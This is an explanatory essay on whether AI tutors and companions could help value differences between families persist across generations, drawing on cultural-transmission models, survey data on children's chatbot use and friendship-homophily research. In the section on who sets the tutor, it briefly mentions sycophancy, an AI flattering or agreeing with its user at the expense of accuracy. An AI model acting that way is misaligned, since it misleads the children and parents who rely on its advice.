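# Could personalized AI tutors and companions entrench value differences across generations?

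## How children acquire values, and where AI now enters

Children learn what to care about mostly from other people, including their parents, teachers and friends. In the past few years, conversational AI has become another source. An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that teaches, and an AI companion is one that people turn to for company, advice or an ongoing relationship.

One ten-year-old might grow up in a devout family that prizes obedience and duty to kin, while another in the same town grows up in a secular family that wants her to question authority. Each does homework with an AI tutor. The devout parents have told theirs to answer moral questions from the standpoint of their faith. The other tutor has stored months of the girl's remarks and gives answers that fit her outlook. Without the tutors, the children would have met some of the same teachers, books and classmates, and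 their values would probably have ended up a little closer than their parents'. The question is whether AI tutors and companions cause more of the difference between such groups of families to survive into the next generation, and whether it then persists in later generations. Nobody has followed children who grew up with these systems into adulthood, so any answer has to combine models of how values spread, analogies with schools and neighborhoods, and short experiments on how talking with an AI affects people's views.

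### Values and the channels that carry them

Values are lasting views about what is good, right or important, such as the view that children should obey their elders. The claim that strict schools get better exam results is a factual belief, which evidence could overturn, and liking this month's candidate is a passing opinion. Survey research does not always separate the three. Much of the best data on families concerns party loyalty and policy positions, which mix values with group membership.

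The standard terms for how values are passed on come from the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, who borrowed them from epidemiology in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Vertical transmission runs from parents to their children, oblique transmission from other adults and institutions to the young, and horizontal transmission between peers. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added an account of how learners choose whom to copy, for instance by following the majority or the most prestigious person around them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) cite Boyd and Richerson among the researchers who modeled cultural change mathematically, and extend that work to AI.

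A value that passed only from parent to child would stay within family lines. Sharing teachers and friends tends to shrink the differences between children of different families, unless a child's teachers and friends all come from the family's own group.

Children acquire many of their values without instruction. *Familial Origins of Gender Role Attitudes* applies social learning theory to the family. According to this theory, children acquire basic attitudes by watching, imitating and identifying with the people immediately around them. An AI tutor gives them much less to watch, since it can explain why one should visit a sick neighbor but cannot make the visit itself.

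### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a survey scores people from 0 to 100 on how much weight they give to obedience. The devout parents in a town average 70 and the secular parents 30, a gap of 40 points. With ordinary mixing at school, their children grow up to average 60 and 40, a gap of 20 points. The gap ratio, λ, is the fraction of the parents' gap that remains among their children, which here is 0.5.

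AI could push the groups further apart, with children at 80 and 20 and λ at 1.5, which is what most people picture when they hear "polarization". It could also stop the groups from converging, so that the children average 70 and 30, like their parents, and λ is 1. A survey would then show no change, but the gap between the children would be twice what ordinary mixing would have left, and after three generations it would be 40 points instead of 5. Value divergence, meaning a difference in values between groups of families, is entrenched when it persists from one generation to the next.

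Children might also move away from their parents' views. If both groups' children moved toward a common outlook and averaged 35 and 25, the gap between the groups would fall to 10 points, but the devout parents would be 35 points from their own children. That distance is a generation gap, and it can grow while the groups converge. A parent who complains that a chatbot is turning a child against the family's beliefs is describing a generation gap, which is not evidence that the groups are separating.

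Groups can also grow further apart while their values change in the same direction. The political scientist Christian Welzel uses the term "emancipative values" for values that favor individual freedom over obedience to the group. *Cultures and Persons* reports that these values rose in almost every nation sampled, but at different speeds. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports that between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

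### How closely children resemble their parents

American children closely resemble their parents in religion and party, but much less in most other things. Alan Cooperman of the Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 81 percent of Republican parents had teenagers who were Republican or leaned that way, and 89 percent of Democratic parents had Democratic ones. Among Protestant, Catholic and religiously unaffiliated parents, 81 to 86 percent had teenagers who shared their affiliation. Parents do not seem to push their children to share their politics. Only 16 percent find it extremely or very important that their children share their party, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *When it comes to religion and politics parents are more influential*.

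Those teenagers still lived at home. To study what happens later, researchers rely on the Youth-Parent Socialization Study, which began in 1965 with more than 1,600 American high school seniors and their parents. As ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* recounts, the study returned to both generations in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and by the last wave it also included the seniors' own children. Using the first interviews, Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi (1968) calculated a correlation of 0.47 between parents and children on party identification, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.29 on prayer in schools, 0.13 on whether an elected communist should be allowed to take office, and 0.05 on whether people may make speeches against religion. The last two questions concern tolerance as a general principle, so they come nearest to values in the sense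 used here, and on both the children's answers were only weakly related to their parents'. Answers to single survey questions are noisy, which lowers all of these correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between party identification and the tolerance questions.

In *Politics across Generations*, Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) compared the parent-child pairs from 1965 with those from 1997 and found much the same pattern a generation later. Parents who cared about politics and held steady views passed on more of them, and children who adopted their parents' views early held on to them more firmly as adults. The political scientist Clinton Jenkins, whose work ICPSR summarizes, found the same advantage for parents whose views were consistently liberal or conservative. Such parents might welcome an AI tutor that gives their children consistent answers.

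Resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Pete Hatemi, a political scientist at Penn State, complains in PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* that the field has treated a parent-child correlation as if it were transmission. A child has to perceive the parent's view correctly and then adopt it. With Christopher Ojeda, Hatemi found in 2015 that more than half of American children either misread their parents' party or rejected it. (Cooperman's higher figures cover teenagers living at home and count those who only lean toward a party.)

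Genes are the other complication, since parents pass those on as well. Twin studies compare identical with fraternal pairs. If identical twins are more alike in their views, researchers attribute the difference to genes and any remaining likeness to shared upbringing. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) attributed about half of the variation in an overall score of conservatism to genes, and rather little to shared upbringing. For party identification, they attributed 14 percent to genes and around 40 percent to upbringing. Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no genetic influence on political attitudes in adolescence, when shared environment accounted for the likeness between twins. Genetic influence appeared in early adulthood, around the time people leave home.

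Adoption studies suggest that parents' influence persists after children move out. These studies separate upbringing from genes more directly because adoptive parents pass on no genes. Abrahamson and colleagues (2002) found that parents influenced conservatism and religiousness among adopted and biological children aged 12 to 15. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, and still found influence from the parental environment, strongest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

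These percentages do not set an upper limit on AI's influence. A heritability figure describes why people in a particular population differed, given the environments they had. Every child in these samples grew up without conversational AI, so the estimates cannot be used to determine how much this new kind of environment would add.

People mostly keep the attitudes and habits they have settled on by early adulthood. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) tested this on 183 attitudes and behaviors in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. When someone's answer changed between the first and second interviews, a third answer close to the second suggested a lasting change, while a return toward the first suggested that the person had a settled disposition and the change was temporary. Most changed answers drifted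 back. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. AI's effects on values are therefore probably largest among the young, and an effect that lasts until about age 25 has a good chance of lasting much longer.

### Whether groups were already diverging

Countries were already diverging on many values before AI tutors arrived. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed 40 questions on values that the World Values Survey has included since 1981. Across 76 countries and 406,185 respondents, they found that national averages had spread further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 percent for views on homosexuality and by 42 percent for views on obedience as a quality in children. The share of Australians who named obedience as important for a child to learn fell from 39 percent when the country first took part to 18 percent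 in the latest round, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 percent.

These are the most dramatic cases. The average divergence was modest and slowed over time, and the gaps on the questions that had diverged most widened little in the later rounds. Neighboring countries grew more alike over the same four decades. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others. This result is the most relevant to families who live in the same town. The national findings are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that contact erases differences, because television, the internet and trade were spreading during those decades.

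In *Coming Apart?* (2018), Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica measured cultural distance between groups in the United States by how well a computer could guess a person's group from what they watched, bought, believed and did with their time. If the guesses improve over the years, the groups have grown more distinct. For most groups and most kinds of data, the distance had stayed broadly constant for decades. Social attitudes were an exception, because they had become a better guide to whether someone was liberal or conservative, and rich or poor. *The Cultural Divide* (2021), by Klaus Desmet and Romain Wacziarg, used the General Social Survey and found that differences between American groups shrank until the late 1990s and then grew, though they were very small compared with the variation within each group. The baseline for the two ten-year-olds is therefore roughly stable differences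 between most groups, with political groups drifting apart. Against that baseline, an AI that merely preserved existing differences would be hard to detect in the data.

### What children do with AI now

Most older children in the countries with good surveys already use chatbots. The newest large survey, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on November 24 by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 81 percent had used one in the previous six months. Accounts differ on which children this figure covers. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives internet users aged 8 to 17, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives ages 11 to 17. Use tends to rise with age, so the share among 11- to 17-year-olds is about four in five or more on either reading, but the figure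 is doubtful for the youngest children. In May, Ofcom (2026) had put AI use at 56 percent of all 8- to 17-year-olds.

What children use AI for matters a good deal to the question of values. Help with a history essay may convey many values, while help with fractions conveys few. Like Ofcom's survey, three others asked what AI was used for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's autumn 2025 survey of American teenagers. *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026) covers seven regions of China in summer 2025. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, dates from early 2026.

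| Survey | Who answered | Any use | Schoolwork or learning | Advice or feelings | Company or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (Children of the Digital Age) | 2,004 children aged 8–17 | 81% | 53% of users | not given | 9% of users |
| US (McClain and colleagues) | 1,458 teens aged 13–17 | 64% | 54% of all teens | 12% of all teens | 16% of all teens |
| China (Zou) | over 8,500 school pupils | over 60% | 71% | over 35%, including chat | see previous column |
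| Australia (eSafety) | 1,950 children aged 10–17 | 78% assistants, 8% companions | 91% of users, including information and translation | 33% of users for advice on what to do, 22% about feelings | 17% of users |

The rows are hard to compare because Pew counts all teenagers, while the British and Australian surveys count only users. Zou attributes the Chinese 71 percent to "respondents", but this presumably means users too, since just over 60 percent had used AI at all. Differences in wording must also matter. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most American children turn to chatbots for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious, far more than the 12 percent Pew found using them for emotional support a year earlier.

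Still, schoolwork or learning is much more common than the more personal uses in all four surveys. Advice is the most relevant use here, because a child who asks what to do about a friend who lied is asking a question about values. Children also seek advice from the ordinary tools they use for homework. Only 8 percent of the Australian children had tried a product sold as a companion, but half of those who used general assistants had used them for something personal or social. In China, 46.4 percent of the pupils said they would rather talk to AI than to real people when upset. A rural headmaster there told Zou that many pupils reach AI through their grandparents' phones because their parents are away working in cities.

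Younger children use AI too. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used one, including more than a third of nine-year-olds. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of those aged 9 to 17 would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking a trusted adult. Children can now talk with toys as well. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who tucked an AI-enabled stuffed toy into a doll bed and went back to it throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something it had taught her. This is an anecdote about one family, and Shah and Murphy-Reuter's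 larger point is that there is barely any research on such relationships.

### Who sets the tutor

Personalization means adapting an AI's answers to one user, and several parties can do it. The company that makes the model trains it, sets its defaults and decides what customers cannot change. A school or app maker can switch features off and write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation ("you are a patient tutor at a Catholic school"). Where a product allows it, a parent can do the same through account settings or written instructions. The child also personalizes the system, often unintentionally, because many products store facts from earlier chats and give them to the model in later ones. eSafety finds this feature, known as memory, in both assistants and companions. Companies also train models on users' ratings of answers, which usually changes the model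 for everyone at once. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying this training as a form of cultural selection, in which machine behaviors survive or disappear according to human preferences. One known by-product is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The state can regulate all of this. China's education ministry bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own for assignments, and is less restrictive with high school pupils.

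Which channel an AI belongs to depends on who controls it. If it follows the parents' instructions, it extends vertical transmission into hours when they are not in the room. If a school, company or ministry controls it, the transmission is oblique, as with a textbook, though an AI can also respond to the child. An AI that adapts to the child is harder to classify because it reflects what the child brings to it, which at age ten comes largely from home and friends. The devout parents in the example, who wrote careful instructions, may be unusual. More than four in ten American children told Common Sense Media (2026) that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety, which suggests that in many homes the company's defaults and the child's own habits mostly determine how the AI behaves.

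## Parents: what happens when shaping a child's values gets cheaper

Teaching a child to pray, or to question authority, takes hours that parents would otherwise spend working or sleeping. The devout parents in the example may have spent one evening writing instructions that their tutor then follows every afternoon for years. If AI reduces the time parents need to pass on their values, they will probably do more of it. The effect on a whole society is harder to predict, because parents in every other group can do more of it too.

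Economists have a standard model of this problem. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) adapted the mathematics of Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, which takes the strength of vertical (parent-to-child) transmission as given, by letting parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their values.

### Two traits and fixed rates

Suppose every adult in a town holds one of two traits, a (obedience comes first) or b (independence comes first), and raises one child. The share of adults with trait a is q. A child of an a parent takes the parent's trait directly with probability τa, the parental transmission rate. Otherwise the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole town, who has trait a with probability q. The chance that an a parent has an a child is therefore

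P(aa) = τa + (1 − τa)q

With τa at 0.4 and the town split evenly, this gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. Almost half of that, 0.3, comes from cases where the parents failed to pass on the trait and the child happened to pick it up from someone else.

In each generation, group a loses the children of a parents who copy b adults, which is a fraction q(1 − τa)(1 − q) of all children. It gains (1 − q)(1 − τb)q from b families. Subtracting losses from gains leaves

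change in q = q(1 − q)(τa − τb)

Only the difference between the two rates matters. If the rates are fixed and a's is higher, a grows in every generation until b has disappeared. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and equal groups at the start, a gains 2.5 percentage points in the first generation and reaches 90 percent after about 22 generations. This prediction fits badly with the survival of small religious and ethnic groups among much larger ones. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier (2010) write that the resilience of such groups motivated much of the research in this field.

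### Why chosen effort keeps both groups alive

Bisin and Verdier assume "imperfect empathy": parents care about their children but judge the children's future lives by the parents' own preferences. Each parent therefore sees some loss in having a child with the other trait. Economists call the size of this loss "cultural intolerance", though it need not involve any hostility. Each additional unit of effort costs the parent more than the last. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of effort τ is τ²/2.

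Extra effort pays off only if the child would otherwise have copied someone from the other group, which happens with probability 1 − q for an a parent. The benefit of a little more effort is therefore (1 − q) times the parent's intolerance, and its cost is τ. Parents stop where the two are equal:

τ = (1 − share of own group) × intolerance

Suppose 10 percent of the adults in a town are devout and both groups have an intolerance of 0.5. Devout parents choose a rate of 0.45 because almost everyone their children meet is secular. Secular parents choose 0.05 because their children already meet mostly secular people. The devout share then rises from 10 to 13.6 percent in one generation. As the group grows, its parents lower their rate, and growth stops when the two groups' rates are equal, here at a share of one half. More generally, a group's long-run share is its intolerance divided by the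 sum of the two groups' intolerances. Bisin and Verdier prove that the population reaches this mix from any starting point where both traits are present. Their proof depends on parents treating society as a substitute for their own effort, so that they do less when more of their neighbors agree with them.

### What cheaper effort does

Bisin and Verdier did not apply their model to AI. The calculation that follows does so by adding one number, κ, for the price of effort, so that the cost becomes κτ²/2 and parents choose

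τ = (1 − share of own group) × intolerance / κ

Earlier work has changed the cost of effort in this way. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a version of the model by Panebianco and Verdier (2017) in which this cost depends on how many social ties a family has. The cost enters the equation in the same place, and both traits still survive.

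With two equal groups and an intolerance of 0.5 in each, the results are as follows.

| Price of effort (κ) | Parental transmission rate (τ) | Chance that a child keeps the parent's trait | Correlation with a great-grandparent (τ³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

In this setting, the correlation between parent and child is τ. A great-grandparent is three generations from the child, so their correlation is τ³.

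Each group makes up half the population in every row, so a survey counting devout and secular adults would find no change as the price fell. But people's beliefs would become much easier to predict from their ancestors' beliefs. At a price of 1, a person's beliefs match their great-grandmother's 51 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. At 0.3, they match 79 percent of the time, and the two groups are becoming hereditary. If children mix freely outside the home, τ is also the gap ratio λ, so after three generations at that price, the 40-point gap between the town's devout and secular families would still be 23 points.

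Jennings and Niemi's correlation for party identification is close to the middle row, and their figures for tolerance are below the top row. Real correlations also reflect genes and shared neighborhoods, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

Nobody has measured how much easier AI makes it to shape a child's values, and the three κ figures are invented. The bottom row is the least reliable because, with a cost of κτ²/2, parents can be certain of passing on their trait once κ falls to 0.25. In the general version of the model, certainty has an infinite cost, which seems more realistic. AI also makes only part of what parents do easier. Bisin and Verdier's examples of parental effort are spending time with the child and choosing a culturally uniform neighborhood and school. A tutor can replace some of the time and perhaps some of the schooling, but it doesn't change where the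 family lives. The model also assumes that a child who does not take the parent's trait can copy any adult in town. That would no longer hold in a community that used AI to keep outside influence away, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris fears some might.

Parents do not necessarily gain free time when effort gets cheaper. In this example, total spending on effort rises from 0.03 to 0.10 as the price falls from 1 to 0.3, because parents make much more effort. Bisin and Verdier had already found that parents in their model spend more on shaping their children than would be best for parents as a whole.

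### When only some groups use it

Suppose devout parents adopt AI tutors, which make a given effort to pass on their values half as burdensome, and secular parents do not. The devout share then rises from one half to 56 percent after one generation and about 62 percent after three, and settles at two thirds. Secular parents' rate of effort also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because their children now meet more devout adults. Children in both groups therefore become more likely to get their values directly from their parents.

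Staying out is much riskier with three groups. Bisin, Topa and Verdier, in *Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions*, extended the model to any number of traits and found that a group dies out if its intolerance is too far below that of the others. In the model, making the same effort half as burdensome for a group's parents has the same effect as doubling the group's intolerance. If three groups start with equal size and intolerance, and the burden halves for two of them, the third falls from 33 percent of the population to about 17 percent in three generations and keeps shrinking toward zero, even though its parents care as much as the others do. If parents came to believe this, a group that disliked AI tutors might feel forced to use them anyway.

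### When differences widen

In the two-trait model so far, the groups can become more separate, but the traits themselves cannot move apart. Wu and Zhang (2022), in *Polarization, antipathy, and political activism*, studied a model with left, center and right positions. Suppose a third of the population holds each position, intolerance between neighboring positions is 0.2, and intolerance between left and right is 0.4. A parent on the left then chooses a rate of (0.2 + 0.4)/3, or 0.2. A parent in the center chooses only 0.13, because no adult is more than one position away. Centrist families lose more children to the other positions than they gain, and the center eventually disappears. If left and right are only one and a half times as intolerant of each other as of the center, the center survives with 20 percent of the population.

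Moderates are therefore at risk of disappearing when intolerance grows faster than distance. Cheung and Wu (2016), in *On The Transmission of Continuous Cultural Traits*, found the same for traits measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The only stable outcome in that case is a population split between the two ends of the scale. When intolerance grows more slowly than distance, that split is unstable and more varied populations can last. In both models children copy an existing adult, so nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme adult, and the average distance between people grows because moderates disappear.

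Whether intolerance follows such a curve is uncertain. Wu and Zhang note that in the United States, between 1994 and 2016, the share of Republicans with a very unfavorable view of the other party rose from 21 to 58 percent, and the share of Democrats from 17 to 55 percent. They also show that strongly intolerant parents are more successful at passing on their values than mildly intolerant ones, which would push a population toward the dangerous curve over time. But other causes could explain the American trends, and Wu and Zhang did not measure the curve itself. Their model also implies, oddly, that schools could protect moderation by teaching moderates to be less tolerant, because the center survives if centrists dislike the extremes more than half as strongly as the extremes dislike each other.

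Making it easier for parents to shape a child's values would raise every parent's rate in the same proportion, so it would not affect whether the center survives. If it were half as hard, the center would shrink or recover twice as fast.

The argument so far assumes that a child copies a value whole from one person. That is plausible for religious affiliation, but a child's views on obedience may be more of a compromise between what she hears at home and elsewhere. In blending models, a child's value is a weighted average of her parent's and society's. Cheung and Wu note that in these models imperfect empathy alone cannot keep groups' values apart. Everyone drifts toward the social average, and more effort by parents only slows the drift.

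Parents might respond by instilling values more extreme than their own. Michaeli and Wu (2022), in *Fighting polarization with (parental) internalization*, model parents who do this because they expect their children's peers to pull them toward the middle. Under some conditions, each generation becomes more polarized than the last. The tendency weakens when parents care enough about the discomfort of a child who does not fit in. An AI companion that shared the family's outlook might ease that discomfort, giving parents less reason to moderate the values they instill.

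*Multigenerational Transmission of Culture* (Spiro, 2019) reached a milder result for parents who also care about their grandchildren and later descendants. They too behave more extremely than they would like, which can slow a minority's convergence on the mainstream but doesn't stop it. For example, a parent might be 40 points from the mainstream and give each later generation 90 percent of the weight of the one before. If her conduct has half of the influence on her child, Spiro's formula implies that she behaves as if she were 61 points away, and her child ends up 30 points from the mainstream instead of 20. If her influence rises to 80 percent, the child ends up 39 points away.

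In Spiro's model, a parent has to live more strictly than she wants to in order to instill stricter values in her child, and this restrains her. She can tell an AI tutor to be stricter without changing how she lives, so AI could remove that restraint. But a child whose tutor praises daily prayer will notice whether her parents pray, so their own behavior may still matter.

### Whether minority parents try harder

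The prediction that most needs testing is that parents try harder to pass on their values when their group is small. Bisin and Verdier first made it for ethnic and religious groups in *Beyond the Melting Pot*, and the main test has been on religion in the United States. *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2004) used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 1996 on 13,790 married people in 23 states. When both parents were Protestant, 92 percent of children were Protestant. When one parent was Protestant and the other Catholic, 51 percent were Protestant, 31 percent were Catholic, and the rest had another religion or none. Members of small groups also married each other far more often than they would have by chance. In Tennessee, Catholics made up 4 percent of the sample, yet 66 percent of them had married another Catholic.

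The survey did not record people's effort, so Bisin and colleagues inferred it by finding the levels of intolerance and cost at which their model best reproduced the marriages and the children's religions. A version in which parents choose their effort fitted better than versions with fixed effort. The estimates for Jewish families largely match the theory's predictions, since where Jews were a small minority, couples in which both partners were Jewish passed on their religion directly about 90 percent of the time.

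The pattern is less simple for Protestants and Catholics. Their effort rises as the group grows, peaks when it makes up about three quarters of the population, and then falls. Bisin and colleagues attribute this to cost, because teaching a religion is harder where few neighbors share it. They estimate that a 50% chance of passing on their religion directly cost Jewish parents about twice as much as Catholic parents, simply because the Jewish group was smaller. If high costs hold small minorities back, cheap AI tutors would matter most to a family that lives hours from the nearest congregation or from anyone else who speaks its language.

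There are good reasons to trust the direction of these results more than their size. Bisin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether parents strongly want to pass on their religion or just find it easy to do so, and AI would change how easy it is. Their model fits the marriage data acceptably, but a standard statistical test rejects it once the data include the children's religions, which are what matter here. People may also marry within their faith for reasons that have little to do with children's beliefs. Chiswick and Lehrer, in *Religious Intermarriage*, note that marriages between faiths are considerably less stable and produce fewer children. Bisin and colleagues tested a version of their model in which marrying within the faith has a fixed benefit. It did worse than the original, but well enough that they accept such benefits may explain part of the pattern.

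Their long-run simulations are a further warning. Starting from the religious mix of New York or Illinois, the model ends with an entirely Jewish population. When Bisin and colleagues split Protestants into Black and white groups, that outcome disappeared, though a small change in one estimate could bring it back. They say the simulations are illustrations, not forecasts.

Evidence on teenagers' peers supports the general idea that parents push back when outside influence grows. *It Takes a Village* models how American parents limit whom their teenagers spend time with. In its simulations, moving a child to a better neighborhood has large effects on the child's skills, but the effects shrink when many children move, because parents respond in ways that keep the newcomers from integrating. Because these effects are on skills, the parallel with values is only an analogy.

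### Parents who do not fit the model

Many parents have only a weak desire for their children to share their politics, so making values easier to shape has little effect on them. With an intolerance of 0.05 and groups of equal size, cutting the cost parameter from 1 to 0.3 raises parents' effort, τ, from 0.03 to just 0.08. Easier shaping would mainly affect the values that parents already guard, most likely religion. Zanaj, Litina and Thill, in *Economics of Cultural Change*, observe that migrants' fertility norms converge on those of their new country fairly quickly, while their religiosity lasts much longer. Parents also consider what will be useful to the child. In the model of Giavazzi and colleagues (2019), which Bisin and Verdier summarize, parents weigh their own trait against the child's economic prospects, and whether a minority assimilates depends partly on that balance.

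Intolerance can change, too, and some people gain from raising it. In a model by Hauk and Mueller (2015), described in Bisin and Verdier's survey, a leader who lives off the group's effort may want the other group to become more hostile, because the leader's own followers then feel outnumbered and work harder to pass their values on to their children. American parents already seem to pass on dislike of the other party along with membership in their own. Tyler and Iyengar, in *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents*, found that adolescents are now as polarized as adults, and that those most likely to voice polarized views share their parents' party and have more polarized parents. The link to parents is a correlation.

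The simple model assumes one parent per child, but real couples divide the work of parenting and sometimes disagree about it. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026) points out that research on AI in the home has mostly treated parents as a single unit, so there is little evidence on what happens when they want different things from a tutor. Bisin and colleagues' work on mixed marriages suggests that disagreement greatly weakens the transmission of values. If one parent writes the tutor's instructions, that parent might gain an advantage over the other in shaping the child's values.

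Parents also have to be able to use the AI tutor. *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families* (2025) cites research in which teenagers often act as the family's digital mentors, while parents contribute context and ethical guidance. Immigrant parents may be among those who most want to pass on a minority culture, but some would have to ask their child to set up the tutor meant to shape the child's values.

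### Children who resist

In the basic model the child is passive, but real children often misread their parents or reject what they hear, as Hatemi and Ojeda found. In later models, parents act first and children then choose an identity under pressure from their peers. Bisin and Verdier's survey also describes a model by Della Lena and Panebianco (2021) in which parents' effort is only partly effective. That model offers a simple way to add children's resistance to the falling-cost example.

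Suppose a child resists 30 percent of what the parents attempt. Each unit of effort then achieves 70 percent of what it did, and parents who know this try only 70 percent as hard because their effort achieves less. Together, the two effects cut direct transmission to 49 percent of its former level, which is enough to cancel the effect of AI halving the burden of each unit of effort. Ordinary stubbornness could therefore offset a large reduction in that burden, provided that AI does not also make children less stubborn.

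*Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* cites research in which parents and children both resist doing homework together and conflict is common. The same review reports that children valued the patience and encouragement of robots that helped them learn. A patient AI tutor could pass on a family's values with fewer fights. It could also backfire if the child discovers that her parents wrote its instructions, and no study has yet tested which outcome is more common. The child's age probably matters a good deal, because a fifteen-year-old with a phone can ask a different chatbot, while a ten-year-old may never wonder why her tutor talks like her father.

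## Peers: who children mix with and how it changes them

The two ten-year-olds also spend much of the day with other children. In the last section's models, a child who did not adopt a parent's value copied an adult picked at random from the whole town. Real children copy from a narrower range of people, because most of the people they spend time with are like them in some way. How fast two groups' values converge depends largely on how narrow that range is. AI could change this by taking up hours that children now spend with one another.

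### Opportunity and preference

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found homophily in every kind of tie, from marriage to casual acquaintance. In the United States it was strongest for race and ethnicity, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey, only 8 percent of adults who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters named anyone of another race.

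Children's friends would often resemble them even if friendships formed at random. In a school where nine pupils in ten are Catholic, a Catholic girl who ignores religion when choosing friends will still have mostly Catholic friends. McPherson and colleagues call the similarity that random meeting would produce "baseline homophily", and anything beyond it "inbreeding homophily". They warn against treating the excess as pure choice, because clubs, streets and workplaces sort people before anyone chooses a friend, and people who share one trait often share several. A devout boy may have devout friends because his parents drive him to a youth group every Friday.

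A mixed school will bring children of different groups together if they are strangers because they rarely meet, but if they prefer their own group, they will sort themselves again inside the building. In *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) estimated the two causes separately, using friendships recorded in 84 American schools in 1994–95. They extended a model from their earlier paper, *An Economic Model of Friendship* (2009), in which students meet at random, perhaps with a bias toward their own group, and stop looking for friends when one more is no longer worth the time. A student who strongly prefers her own group will keep looking for longer, and make more friends, where that group is large. The researchers could therefore infer students' preferences from how the number of friends they made varied with a school's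 racial mix. They then estimated the bias in meeting as whatever else was needed to explain the mix of friends.

The estimates differed by race. Black students valued a friend of another race 55 percent as much as a Black friend, compared with 65 percent for Hispanic students, 75 percent for White students and 90 percent for Asian students, each relative to a friend of their own race. According to the model's formula, a Black student would make about 54 percent more friends if 80 percent of the people she met were Black instead of 20 percent. The same increase in the share of Asian people an Asian student met would give her only 8 percent more friends. Yet Asian students were among the most likely to meet people of their own race disproportionately. If they made up half of a school, more than 90 percent of the people they met would be Asian. The figure was similar for Black students and above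 70 percent for Hispanic students, while White students showed no meeting bias. Asian students thus mixed mostly with each other despite having little preference for doing so, although meeting bias is partly a choice because it includes joining activities that one's own group dominates.

These results concern race, but friends also tend to share values. This similarity is poor evidence that they influence each other. McPherson and colleagues describe studies that followed teenagers over time and found that friends were alike in school achievement and marijuana use mainly because similar teenagers had become friends. They think the same is almost certainly true of political views. People also overestimate how far their friends agree with them, because friends avoid the subjects on which they differ. To learn how much children change one another, researchers need cases where neither the children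 nor their families chose whom the children met.

### Separate groups inside mixed schools

Children from different groups may attend the same school and still not mix. *Race, School Integration, and Friendship Segregation in America* (Moody, 2001) used the same national survey, in which some 90,000 students named up to five male and five female friends. On average, the odds that a student would name a given schoolmate of the same race were 1.84 times the odds for one of another race. The ratio exceeded five in about 8 percent of schools. After Moody allowed for shared clubs, similar behavior and the tendency to befriend friends' friends, the average ratio fell to 1.26. Much of the separation therefore came through factors associated with race, such as belonging to the same team.

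Racially mixed schools can differ greatly in how much friendships divide by race. Moody describes two such schools under invented names. At Countryside High School, White and non-White students formed two distinct networks with few friendships between them. At Mountain Middle School, the main division was between seventh and eighth graders.

Students in more diverse schools usually sorted more by race when choosing friends. Moody measured diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen students are of different races. Among otherwise average schools, the tendency to choose same-race friends rose steeply once that chance passed 0.3, peaked near 0.65 with a ratio of 1.62, and had fallen to 1.33 at 0.8. A school split evenly between two groups has a value of 0.5, well within the range where the tendency rises steeply. If religion works as race does, a town divided equally between devout and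 secular families has roughly the mix at which children begin to sort themselves.

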